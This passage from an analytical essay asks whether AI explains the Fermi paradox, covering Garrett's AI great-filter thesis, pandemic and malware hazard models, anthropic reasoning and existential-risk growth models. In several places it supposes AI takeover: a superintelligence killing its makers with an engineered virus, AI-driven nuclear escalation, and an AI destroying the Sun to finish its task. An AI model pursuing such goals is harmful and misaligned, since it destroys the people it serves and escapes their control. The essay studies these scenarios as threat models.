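In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) defends the explanation that Grace's point seems to exclude. He proposes that AI ends almost all technical civilisations before they settle more than one planet. On Earth, superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining colony elsewhere could take many decades or centuries. Garrett expects other civilisations to develop the two technologies in the same order, so they would face the dangers of AI while everyone still lives on one planet. He suggests that technical civilisations typically last 100 to 200 years.

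Garrett compares this with the evidence using the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending radio signals at any one time. It multiplies the rate at which they appear by how long they last. On his optimistic assumptions, one appears every hundred years. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time. Our most sensitive radio telescopes look at small patches of sky, so they would probably miss them.

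The short lives of civilisations explain why we hear no radio signals, but not why we see no machines. At one civilisation every hundred years, 50 million would have appeared in our galaxy over the past five billion years. If just one in a million had left behind machines that spread, there would have been 50 waves of expansion. Something must have stopped the machines in practically all 50 million cases.

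Garrett describes two ways AI could end a civilisation. In one, rival states build AI into their weapons before it is superintelligent, and its rapid decisions turn a conflict into a global nuclear war. Garrett says this would destroy the machines as well as their makers. That is plausible, since machines at that stage would probably still need people.

In Garrett's other scenario, a superintelligence regards its makers as a waste of energy and space and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. He doubts that it would need biological beings to keep running, so only the makers die. He also grants that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy. Nobody has seen such a civilisation, which he takes as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. By the end of the paper, the machines are dying too, but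 he never says what kills them. He can't infer the cause from the silence, because the silence is what his theory is supposed to explain.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), an article on the space exploration website Centauri Dreams, raises the same problem. It allows that Garrett's figure of 100 to 200 years might fit biological civilisations, but asks whether it also fits the machines that replace them. One reader found it illogical that AI would help its makers explore space but never do so itself.

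Garrett's war scenario does meet Grace's condition. But the war would have to happen on nearly every planet before the machines could look after themselves, and leave no survivors able to try again. Even a full-scale nuclear war on Earth would probably leave some people alive. Such wars may well end many civilisations, but it is much harder to believe that they end all but one in 50 million.

If Garrett were right about war, we should concentrate on keeping AI away from decisions about nuclear weapons, because no successor would be ready in time to help. He recommends regulating AI and settling other planets. Distant settlements would give some protection against a war on Earth but much less against a superintelligence. Another reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that machines can withstand more acceleration than people, so they might reach the colony before the settlers.

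### Testing a biotechnology filter

Engineered pandemics were on Hanson's list of remaining candidates, and a simple model lets us calculate how strong a filter they could be. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, assumes that *E* people or groups each have the means to end their civilisation. Each independently has the same small chance, *P*, of using them in any year, deliberately or by accident, and the first use always ends the civilisation. The chance that the civilisation survives *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*). When *P* is small, the hazard rate is close to *E* × *P*, and half of such civilisations are gone after about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

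Sotos thinks *E* could become very large because the knowledge that cures genetic diseases could also be used to cause them. He found more than 1.5 million names on scientific papers about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He also imagines a future in which hospitals around the world employ a million people to design viruses that treat individual patients, especially those with cancer.

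If each of those million people has only a one-in-a-billion chance per year of ending civilisation, the hazard rate is 0.001 a year, and half of all civilisations in this position are lost within about 700 years. After 56,000 years, only one in 10²⁴ is left. This rate of loss would be enough to account for the entire Great Filter, and 56,000 years is very short in the history of a galaxy.

But this works only if the civilisation remains vulnerable to germs for all 56,000 years. Suppose its machines become self-sufficient a century after the dangerous technology spreads. The chance of losing everything during that century is 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or about 10%. A later virus could still kill all the makers, but the machines would keep running. About nine in ten civilisations would therefore produce successors that could spread through space.

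If the number of people with the dangerous skills grew by 2% a year during the century, about 27% of civilisations would be lost instead of 10%, which is still far too few. The table shows how the result changes with a higher constant hazard.

| Hazard rate per year | Time until half are lost | Share still there after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 690 years | 9 in 10 |
| 0.01 | 69 years | 37 in 100 |
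| 0.1 | 7 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

To account for the whole filter within a century, biotechnology would have to destroy half of all civilisations within about 17 months of becoming widespread. The requirement is lower if most of the filter lies in the past. Hanson pointed out in a 2010 post that if even a tenth of the filter, counted in powers of ten, is still ahead, our chance of ever starting an expansion is below 1%. A 10% loss of civilisations would supply less than a twentieth of one power of ten, out of about 22 for the whole filter.

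Hanson asks whether a pandemic would also prevent other animals on the planet from evolving intelligence later. A germ that killed one species probably would not, which is another weakness of a pandemic as a filter.

A 10% chance of losing civilisation to an engineered pandemic in a century would still be one of the worst dangers people have ever faced, and it might be a good reason to want a backup. The calculation shows only that this danger can't explain the silence if machines become self-sufficient fairly soon. If that took 10,000 years, only about one civilisation in 22,000 would last that long, and if machines never became self-sufficient, Sotos's original result would stand.

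### Machines that stay at home or spread quietly

Perhaps machines usually outlive their makers but do nothing we would notice. Some might complete their goals and stop. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* imagines an AI ordered to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It stimulates everyone's pleasure centres, destroys the Sun to shorten the task, and shuts itself down. Another commenter replied that an AI maximising its certainty of success would send out probes to gather more resources and check that the Sun was really gone. But even if many AIs stopped, the few that didn't would be visible.

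Machines might also decide that expansion is pointless. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov suggested in May 2026 that civilisations will leave more and more of their complex decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see no reason to colonise the galaxy for prestige or romance. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, reports this view and accepts that AI might abandon such projects, but argues that a rational AI could still want copies of its knowledge around other stars in case of a disaster at home.

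Launching the copies would take little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly what a large power station produces in half a day. In 10,000 years, a civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. Crossing the galaxy at that speed would take about 10 million years, or a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If even one old civilisation disagreed with Popov, its probes could have spread across a large region by now.

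Ivliev expresses the case for sending probes as *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe at home, *V* is the value of what would be lost, and *c* is the cost of the probes. This leaves out *q*, the chance that the backup works, so the condition should be *pqV* > *c*. Ivliev's conclusion still holds if the probes are cheap enough to make up for a low *q*.

Ivliev expects the expansion to rely on small probes that lie dormant for long periods, copy themselves only under strict control and give off little heat. Existing searches would easily miss them. The G-HAT survey looked for galaxies in which a civilisation had captured much of the starlight and released it as heat. It found no obvious cases, which is evidence against very large civilisations but not against a few probes on an asteroid.

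Even so, Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation in our part of the galaxy has reached this stage, because its probes should have left some trace in the solar system. This inference is the weakest part of the argument. Ivliev also says that searches for such objects are underdeveloped and that a small, inactive one could be very hard to detect. If the probes are small and inactive, our failure to find any is only weak evidence that no such civilisation exists.

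Hanson's 1998 essay contains a better objection to the idea that machine civilisations stay quiet. Colonies that copy themselves will vary, and those that use more of the matter around them will make more copies. Any region left untouched would need guards against poachers. For the sky to stay dark, every machine civilisation would have to control copying for billions of years without one visible lapse. A single civilisation might manage that, but it is hard to see why all would.

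Fear might keep machine successors quiet. In a discussion of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a commenter proposes a game with 100 players in separate rooms. One is the strongest, but nobody knows which. If the strongest player expands, it wins a large prize and the others get nothing. If it hides, every player who hid gets a small prize, and those who expanded get nothing.

If everyone else hides, a player who expands has a 1 in 100 chance of the large prize. On average, expanding is the better choice only if the large prize is worth more than 100 times the small one. A cautious player might hide even then. But a galaxy contains at least 100 billion stars, so for a civilisation that only wants more resources, the large prize could be billions of times bigger than the small one. Again, one sufficiently strong and bold player would be enough to break the silence.

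Alternatively, the machines may be unable to leave. Another commenter suggests that the smallest industry that can sustain itself might be too big to fit in a starship. Civilisations would then expand only as far as they could ship spare parts. This is more convincing than an explanation based on choice because the same engineering limit would apply to everyone. It also fits the fact that making a single advanced chip requires many mines and factories. But nobody knows whether such a limit exists, and a patient machine civilisation would have millions of years to find a smaller design or build a larger ship.

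Another suggestion is that machines do spread, but too fast for anyone to see them coming. A wave moving at 99.9% of the speed of light would reach the far side of the galaxy only about 100 years after the light from its launch. The usual reply is that many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so if such waves were common, one would probably have reached Earth before humans evolved. In that case, most civilisations that saw an empty sky would live much earlier in the history of the universe than we do.

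If machines stay at home or spread quietly, the silence is not evidence against premise 2. Successors might be common and last as long as their stars. Ours could still preserve sentience after a catastrophe on Earth, although they might never create the enormous future populations that Bostrom and Barnett have in mind. If fear keeps machines quiet, our own successors would be safer not spreading. If the waves are real, someone else's machines could destroy ours with almost no warning.

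### Machines that stop when their makers die out

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes a gentler late filter, in which intelligent species stop having enough children. His model gives a world population of about 10 million by 2549 and 10,000 by 3002 if women average 1.35 children in the long run. He expects alien species to decline for similar reasons. He argues that animals at the top of the food chain have few young, medicine keeps those young alive, contraception lets parents choose, and parents with comfortable lives have other things to do.

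Dougan acknowledges that machines could succeed extinct biological life, and he asks why they have not colonised the galaxy. He answers that machines never become conscious. They remain tools, and they stop working when the last of their makers dies. He also infers from their absence that they cannot become conscious, because otherwise we would see them spreading through the universe.

This inference fails because an early filter would produce the same silence whether or not machines can be conscious. A machine also wouldn't need to be conscious to spread, since it could follow instructions to copy itself without feeling anything. Hanson remarks that crabgrass colonises new ground without needing a purpose. Even if someone proved that machines cannot be conscious, Dougan would still have to explain their absence.

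Depopulation is also very slow. Lee's median forecast puts self-sufficient machines about fifty years away, when Dougan's model still has roughly 10 billion people alive. A shrinking workforce would give companies a stronger reason to automate. Of all the proposed late filters, depopulation leaves the most time to build a successor. To explain the silent sky, it would also have to affect every group within every species, since any group that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population. Dougan sees no evidence that falling birth rates will recover, but his data come from a few decades on one planet.

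In a more modest version of his idea, machines might be able to maintain themselves but still shut down because their instructions were to serve people and no people were left. If machines normally behave that way, a self-sufficient backup would also need instructions to carry on without its owners. Developers have good reason to avoid building such a system, because an AI that keeps itself running whatever happens to people could be dangerous while people are still alive. But this explains the silence only if no civilisation ever took that risk, and people who want a backup might well take it.

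### Machines that destroy themselves

The most direct way to rescue Garrett's theory is to suppose that machines outlive their makers only briefly. Sotos says his model could apply to networks of intelligent machines, with malicious software in place of germs. He expects designed software to vary less than living things do, so a single attack might disable a larger share of the population, possibly all of it if every machine ran the same program.

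As a filter, this has the same problem as biotechnology. If the machines have a 0.1% chance of being destroyed each year and take 1,000 years to establish colonies around other stars, about 37% of them would succeed. To stop all but one of Garrett's 50 million civilisations, the hazard would have to continue at that rate for nearly 18,000 years before any of them established colonies. Sotos recommends treating each inhabited planet as a separate civilisation, because one attack is unlikely to end them all. Malicious software could spread between colonies by radio, but a colony that refused incoming messages would be much safer.

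A physical trap might be more reliable. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggests that every technological civilisation eventually performs some experiment with an unforeseen result that wrecks its planet. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so the trap could catch civilisations that had nothing else in common, and it would destroy machines along with any makers who were still alive. The evidence from cosmic rays makes this unlikely for particle accelerators, but an experiment that created conditions not found in nature could still be dangerous in ways nobody foresaw. The trap would explain the silent sky only if nearly every civilisation performed such an experiment before settling distant planets.

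If machines reliably destroy themselves, premise 2 could be true of a pandemic and still be falsely reassuring. The machines would outlast the people but later destroy themselves, so the backup would add perhaps a few centuries of sentience. And if the danger comes from experiments that only superintelligent machines could carry out, building those machines sooner would bring the danger closer.

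## How far the silent sky should move an estimate

Machines might stay quiet, stop working or destroy themselves, and any of these could explain why we see no sign of them. But we need such an explanation only if other civilisations once existed that could have built such machines. If no other civilisation ever got as far as we have, the sky would be silent whether or not machines can outlive their makers.

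### A calculation with two unknowns

Let *N* be the number of other civilisations that reached our stage early enough and near enough for us to have seen what became of them. Let *m* be the chance that machines replace such a civilisation and then spread visibly. If the civilisations' fates are independent, the chance that we see nothing is (1 − *m*)^*N*.

| Value of *m* | *N* = 0 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 1,000 |
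|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10³⁰¹ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 | 2 in 10⁴⁶ |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The silence rules out *N* and *m* both being large. As a rule of thumb, *m* must be below about 3/*N* for silence to have even a 5% chance, so with a thousand civilisations *m* would have to be below about 0.3%. But if *N* is zero, the silence is no evidence about *m*, which is why the left-hand column has the same value in every row.

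Suppose you think *N* is either 0 or 1,000 and *m* is either 0.1 or 0.001, with all four combinations equally likely. The silence rules out 1,000 civilisations with an *m* of 0.1. It also counts somewhat against 1,000 civilisations with an *m* of 0.001, which would produce a silent sky only 37% of the time. The chance that *N* is zero rises from 50% to 84%, but the chance that *m* is 0.1 falls only from 50% to 42%. If you had been certain that *N* was 1,000, the chance that *m* is 0.1 would have fallen to practically nothing.

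A small *m* is also compatible with premise 2. If machines replaced half of all civilisations, half of those machine populations lasted, and one in 250 of the lasting ones spread visibly, *m* would be only 0.001.

### How many civilisations there have been

Nobody knows *N*, and people who estimate it by multiplying their best guesses tend to forget how uncertain those guesses are. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a toy example. Nine factors are multiplied to give the chance that a star produces a civilisation, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its whole range, the galaxy is empty about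 21% of the time, because a few low draws can make the product tiny.

They then did the same with the Drake equation. They were by far the most uncertain about how often life begins, and let that rate vary over many tens of orders of magnitude. Before taking the silence into account, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

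The silence raises these figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The low figures are based only on the failure to find signals from the few stars astronomers have searched. The high ones are based on the fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy, which is more relevant to machines that spread.

The absence of settlers changed estimates of the past factors far more than those of the future factors. The median estimate for the share of habitable planets where life begins fell from 0.64 to 3 in 10³⁸, while the median lifetime of a detectable civilisation stayed at about a million years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct.

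That conclusion depends on the ranges they chose. They assumed that at least 1% of civilisations become detectable, so the model could not attribute much of the silence to that step. They acknowledge that the result could change if this factor were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the past covered less than seven orders of magnitude. For example, if life begins on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, the observable universe would contain about a thousand detectable civilisations even with every other factor at the bottom of its range. That much confidence is hard to justify now because nobody knows how life began, but the discovery of a separate origin of life on Mars would largely justify it.

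*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) gives another reason not to be surprised by the silence. It estimates the chance that we would have received a signal from another civilisation since the Space Age began, and finds that we should expect to have heard nothing if Earth's evolutionary timetable is typical. This result matters less for machine successors, which would have had billions of years to reach us rather than a few decades.

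### Civilisations beyond our view

Other civilisations could also be numerous but too far away to count towards *N*. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. If evolution has to complete several hard steps, the chance that it does so on a given planet rises steeply with the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last about two thousand times as long, so most civilisations ought to appear long after ours.

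Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that some civilisations are "grabby", meaning they expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control and prevent new civilisations from arising there. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that arises independently has to do so early. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

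We are unlikely to see a civilisation that expands at nearly the speed of light, because it would arrive soon after its light. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) shows that if civilisations expand at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, a share *v*³ of those whose light could have reached us would already have arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, that share is 73%. We could exist only if none had arrived, so we are much less likely to see an expanding civilisation than its size would suggest. At half the speed of light, the share is only 12.5%, so a silent sky would be more surprising.

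The grabby model also connects our prospects with the number of civilisations that never expand. If one in *R* civilisations becomes grabby, our chance is 1/*R*, unless we know something that sets us apart. *R* would have to be more than about 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. So anyone who gives our descendants, human or artificial, a better than 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading should also think that probably no other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy.

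The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* later challenged the model. It used what it took to be the same assumptions about observers but found an 85% chance that our descendants will never meet a grabby civilisation. The difference between the results depends largely on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they can't, we are not especially early, and we don't need a deadline to explain why we appeared when we did.

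### The self-indication assumption

The calculations with *N* and *m* took our existence as given. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence is instead evidence for hypotheses on which more observers are in our situation.

SIA changes the weights of the four combinations. If *N* is 0, our region contains one civilisation at our stage. If *N* is 1,000, it contains 1,001, so SIA gives the second case 1,001 times as much weight. The chance that *m* is 0.1 then falls from 42% to about 0.3%. The silence rules out crowded regions where machines often spread, and SIA nearly rules out empty ones. That leaves a crowded region where hardly any civilisation spreads, which means a late filter.

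Grace also applied SIA to AI. If our future includes an expanding AI, we are probably the first civilisation in a vast region to reach this point, since an earlier one would have left visible effects. If there will be no such expansion, many civilisations could be in our position. SIA therefore counts against an AI expansion, whether the AI helps its makers or kills them.

SIA also counts against the idea that life is rare. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* considers the possibility that life can travel between stars. Universes where this happens might have a billion times as many civilisations, so SIA suggests that we live in one of them. Life could then be common in our galaxy even if it almost never starts from scratch, and the silence would need some other explanation.

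SIA doesn't favour crowding without limit, however. Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, compares three hypotheses about the 10²² stars in the observable universe:

- With one civilisation for every 10¹⁰ stars, there would be a trillion of them, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us.
- With one for every 10²⁰ stars, there would be about 100, and they might all be too far away to have arrived yet.
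- With one for every 10³⁰ stars, there would probably be no others.

SIA favours the middle hypothesis over the last by a factor of 10¹⁰. In Finnveden's full model, other civilisations colonise an average of 95% of the reachable universe before anything from Earth gets there. If that is right and those civilisations create something of value, a backup on Earth would save much less of the distant future than Bostrom and Barnett suppose.

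In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) derive a general rule for how the silent sky should change an estimate of *q*, the chance that a civilisation like ours eventually expands across the cosmos by any route. The rule is to divide the probability you originally gave each value of *q* by that value, then rescale so that the total is 1. If you considered 0.1 and 0.001 equally likely, the odds become 1 to 100, and the chance that *q* is 0.1 falls to about 1%.

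The rule assumes great uncertainty about how common civilisations are. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰ as equally plausible for the rate at which civilisations like ours appear. Suppose we give *N* the same range. Our observations limit only the product of *N* and *q*, because few expanding civilisations could mean few civilisations or few that expand. If *q* is 0.1, *N* can be up to about 10, which leaves 101 of the 110 orders of magnitude. If *q* is 0.001, *N* can be up to about 1,000, which leaves 103. If the two values of *q* started out equally likely, the odds without SIA are now 101 to 103, and the chance that *q* is 0.1 has fallen only from 50% to 49.5%. SIA weights each value of *N* in proportion to *N*, so the higher limit on *N* changes the odds about a hundredfold.

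This pessimism applies to every independent danger that all civilisations face. Suppose *q* is the chance of surviving until expansion becomes possible, multiplied by the chance of then expanding. SIA lowers our estimates of both chances, so someone who wants a backup would worry more about an early catastrophe and be less confident that successors would spread. A perfect survey of the sky that found nobody would not change these estimates. Only our own expansion would restore the original estimate of *q*, and that would be too late to help with planning.

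### The self-sampling assumption

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all actual observers in some reference class. SSA does not favour a hypothesis merely because it contains more civilisations like ours. If the class contains only civilisations at our stage, the 42% in the first example stays roughly the same.

The result for a forecast about AI depends on whether AIs belong to the class. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose you consider two futures equally likely. In one, AIs replace people after 200 billion humans have been born, and 200 trillion AI minds follow. In the other, AIs never replace people, and 2 trillion humans are born in all.

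If only humans count as observers, the chance of having your particular place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion in the future with replacement and 1 in 2 trillion in the future without it. The first chance is ten times the second, so the probability of replacement rises from 50% to 91%. If AIs count as well, the chance of having your place in the future with replacement is only about 1 in 200 trillion, and the probability of replacement falls from 50% to 1%. Both calculations are versions of the doomsday argument, which treats our early position as evidence that there will not be many more observers of our kind.

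So the same facts about people and machines support opposite forecasts. If only conscious beings can be observers, proof that machines can't be conscious would raise the chance of replacement from 1% to 91%, even though it would change nothing about robots, factories or anyone's intentions. This hardly seems a good way to forecast technology, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the class of observers.

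The choice of reference class matters less for the number of civilisations. The Center on Long-Term Risk tried one class limited to civilisations that have not yet expanded and another that included observers in expanding ones. Across three sets of starting assumptions, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was between 64% and 95% under SSA and never above 0.2% under SIA. Whether one uses SSA or SIA therefore matters far more here than any detail of star formation or evolution.

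### Objections to the pessimistic result

Critics usually complain that SIA produces too much certainty from too little evidence. In a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher, a believer in SIA keeps betting that the universe is full of life even as experimental evidence against it piles up. Olson finds a similar problem in his own model. However uncertain you were at first about how often expanding civilisations appear, SIA narrows the answer to a range of about three orders of magnitude. He calls SIA the weakest link in the argument and says it would not be very surprising if SSA or another approach proved more suitable.

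Olson and Ord suggest testing the argument by what it predicts about expansion speed. Slow expansion leaves more room for civilisations like ours to appear, so SIA favours low speeds even more strongly than it favours a low *q*. If you considered top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely, SIA would make you 99.9% sure of the lower one. Evidence that much faster spacecraft were practical would therefore cast doubt on the whole argument, including its pessimism about our survival. But surveys that find no expanding civilisations weaken this test. A perfect survey would return you to 50% on each speed, and Olson and Ord leave open how close present surveys come to that.

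The objection from simulations is more damaging because it assumes SIA. An expanding civilisation could run simulations of people like us, with the same evidence we have. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Bostrom's estimate that the resources of our local supercluster could support 10²⁹ simulated human lives a second. Using 10⁻¹⁷ of those resources for one second would produce a trillion lives, more than all the humans born so far. Since SIA favours hypotheses with more observers in our situation, it favours our being in a simulation.

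This undoes the case for a late filter, because only civilisations that get past the filter can run simulations on this scale. Suppose each runs a fixed number of simulations. For every civilisation at our stage, a *q* of 0.1 then produces a hundred times as many simulated people as a *q* of 0.001. This cancels the odds of 1 to 100 and returns the chance that *q* is 0.1 to 50%. In a forum discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, the model's author reports that SIA does not imply doom once simulations of people like us are included.

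If we are in a simulation, our silent sky may be part of it and provide no evidence about real stars. The future of our Earth would also depend on whoever runs the simulation.

### Judging our own future

Someone who rejects SIA, or is unsure whether to trust it, should let the silent sky change their estimate of our future only a little. In the example with a very wide range for *N*, the chance of the higher value fell to 49.5% without SIA and to 1% with it. A person who gave SIA a one-in-five chance of being right, and weighted the two results accordingly, would end up at about 40%. This averaging is crude and leaves out simulations, which would push the figure back up. Someone with strong independent reasons to think that civilisations like ours are common should give the silence more weight.

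The usual mistake is to treat a fact about typical civilisations as a forecast for ours. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* assumes that whatever can happen here has probably happened in countless other places. Nobody sees the effects of runaway AI among the stars, so the post concludes that something will probably stop AI before its effects are visible from far away, and that we have no good reason to worry about the usual kind of AI catastrophe. One commenter asks why the silence doesn't instead show that we are the only technological civilisation around. The post uses the silence to reject runaway AI but doesn't use it to question the assumption that civilisations like ours are common.

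Even if we knew that civilisations were common and that only one in 1,000 had been replaced by machines that spread, our own chance could differ from that average. Suppose one civilisation in 500 builds self-sufficient machines, and half of those are then replaced by machines that spread. The average is one in 1,000, but a civilisation that has just built such machines has a one-in-two chance. Progress in robotics and chipmaking on Earth could therefore raise our chance 500-fold without any change in what we see in the sky.

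## Sorting risks by whether their date matters

If the silent sky is such weak evidence about our own future, we have to judge the timing reply by the dangers on Earth. According to that reply, a risk that is equally large whenever we face it gives no reason to hurry. That held for the patient awaiting an operation but not for the patient with a weak heart, so we need a way to tell which patient each real catastrophe resembles.

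In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which accrue for as long as the world stays in a given condition, from transition risks, or step risks, which come from making a particular change. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, one of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Its clearest example of a transition risk is AI, where the threat arises only once the transition begins and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the transition takes. People therefore have some reason to leave a dangerous state soon, but a transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay.

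Ord discusses the distinction between state and transition risks in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. He puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6 (quoted in Thorstad 2022, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*). Natural risks are usually state risks, and many man-made risks come from transitions, so the EA Forum entry concludes that most of the total risk comes from transitions to new states. This inference is loose because some man-made risks are state risks. The danger of nuclear war, for example, lasts as long as nuclear weapons do.

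### Three things "does not depend on date" can mean

A one-off risk comes from a single step and is the same size whenever the world takes that step. An escapable risk is a constant yearly risk that some future technology or treaty would end. A permanent risk is a constant yearly risk that nothing can end. The table uses a one-off risk of 5% and a yearly risk of 0.1%, with people taking the step, or reaching the technology, in either 10 or 50 years.

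| Kind of risk | Chance of lasting survival if they act in 10 years | If they act in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | 95% | 95% |
| Escapable | 99% | 95% |
| Permanent | 0 | 0 |

Acting sooner improves the chance of survival only with the escapable risk. Acting 40 years sooner avoids 40 years of exposure to that risk and raises the chance of survival by about four percentage points. With the one-off risk, acting sooner only changes the date of the danger. With the permanent risk, the world lasts 1,000 years on average whatever anyone does.

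Thorstad uses a model of permanent risk that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century has the same value, *v*, and the same chance of catastrophe, *r*, so the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% a century, that is 4*v*, and at 0.1% it is 999*v*. Removing all of this century's risk adds only *v* to the expected value, because the next century is just as dangerous. People in such a world might still want progress early, to enjoy its benefits while they can, but having it early would not make them more likely to survive.

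A risk can be permanent for people even if sentience could escape it. Similarly, the patient's weak heart will never heal, but signing a will ends the danger of dying without one. If people could never remove a hazard but machines would survive it, building those machines would end the exposure to the loss in premise 1. If the hazard would destroy the machines too, the risk would remain permanent for sentience as well.

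### Passing through dangerous levels faster

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) ask how the speed of technological progress affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe. They begin with pure state risk, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A given level may allow people both to engineer germs and to make vaccines against them, and the hazard rate reflects the balance between the two.

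Let *A* be the level of technology, δ(*A*) the yearly hazard at that level, and *s* the speed of progress, in units of technology per year. The world spends 1/*s* years on each unit, so that unit adds δ(*A*)/*s* to cumulative risk. Adding up all the units from today's level, *A*₀, gives

*H* = ∫ δ(*A*)/*s* d*A*, from *A*₀ to infinity.

Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress through any range of technology reduces that range's part of the sum without changing the rest.

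For example, suppose the world has three risky stages ahead of it and then becomes safe.

| Stage | Yearly hazard | Cumulative risk at 50 years a stage | At 25 years a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Middle | 0.4% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Late | 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Total | | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Doubling the speed raises the chance of lasting survival from 74% to 86%, but it lowers the chance of surviving the first 50 years from 95% to 88%. At the slower speed, those years all fall within the early stage, while at the faster speed they also include the whole middle stage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their conference slides, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), that concern for the short term can therefore justify slowing technology even when slowing makes lasting survival less likely.

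Suppose instead that the last stage is never safe, and a hazard of 0.1% a year remains forever. Cumulative risk is then infinite. Going faster through the earlier stages subtracts 0.15 from it, but the total is still infinite, so catastrophe is eventually certain at either speed.

An acceleration that never stops can make survival possible where it was not before. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the hazard falls only like 1/*t*, so cumulative risk grows without limit. If technology grows with the square of time, the hazard falls like 1/*t*², and cumulative risk stays finite.

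Permanent stagnation has the opposite effect, since it holds the hazard at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the past century again, and if the world were set back often enough, humanity would presumably not survive. Aschenbrenner likewise argues in *Securing posterity*, an article for general readers in Works in Progress, that halting growth now would leave us stuck at a high level of risk.

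### A richer world that pays for safety

So far there is no reason to expect the hazard to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a government that can give up consumption to reduce risk. Let *x* be the share of possible consumption that people keep. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β,

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale of the danger. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard, and halving *x* cuts it to a quarter.

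While people are poor, extra consumption is worth a lot to them and they give up none of it for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their lives are worth more, so they eventually start paying for safety and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term they also use for pollution that rises as a country industrialises and falls once it is rich.

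Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. In this model, lasting survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Wellbeing then has a ceiling, so a rich society gains little from consuming more and would lose almost everything in a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate.

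The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the present is its 75th year. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year now, peaks at a little under 0.2% around the 100th year and then declines. The chance of lasting survival from now on is about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43.

They then suppose that technology suddenly advances by ten years. The world skips a decade in which the hazard would have risen from 0.1% to 0.12% a year, which removes about 0.011 from cumulative risk. This multiplies the chance of survival by *e*^0.011, or about 1.011, raising it by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

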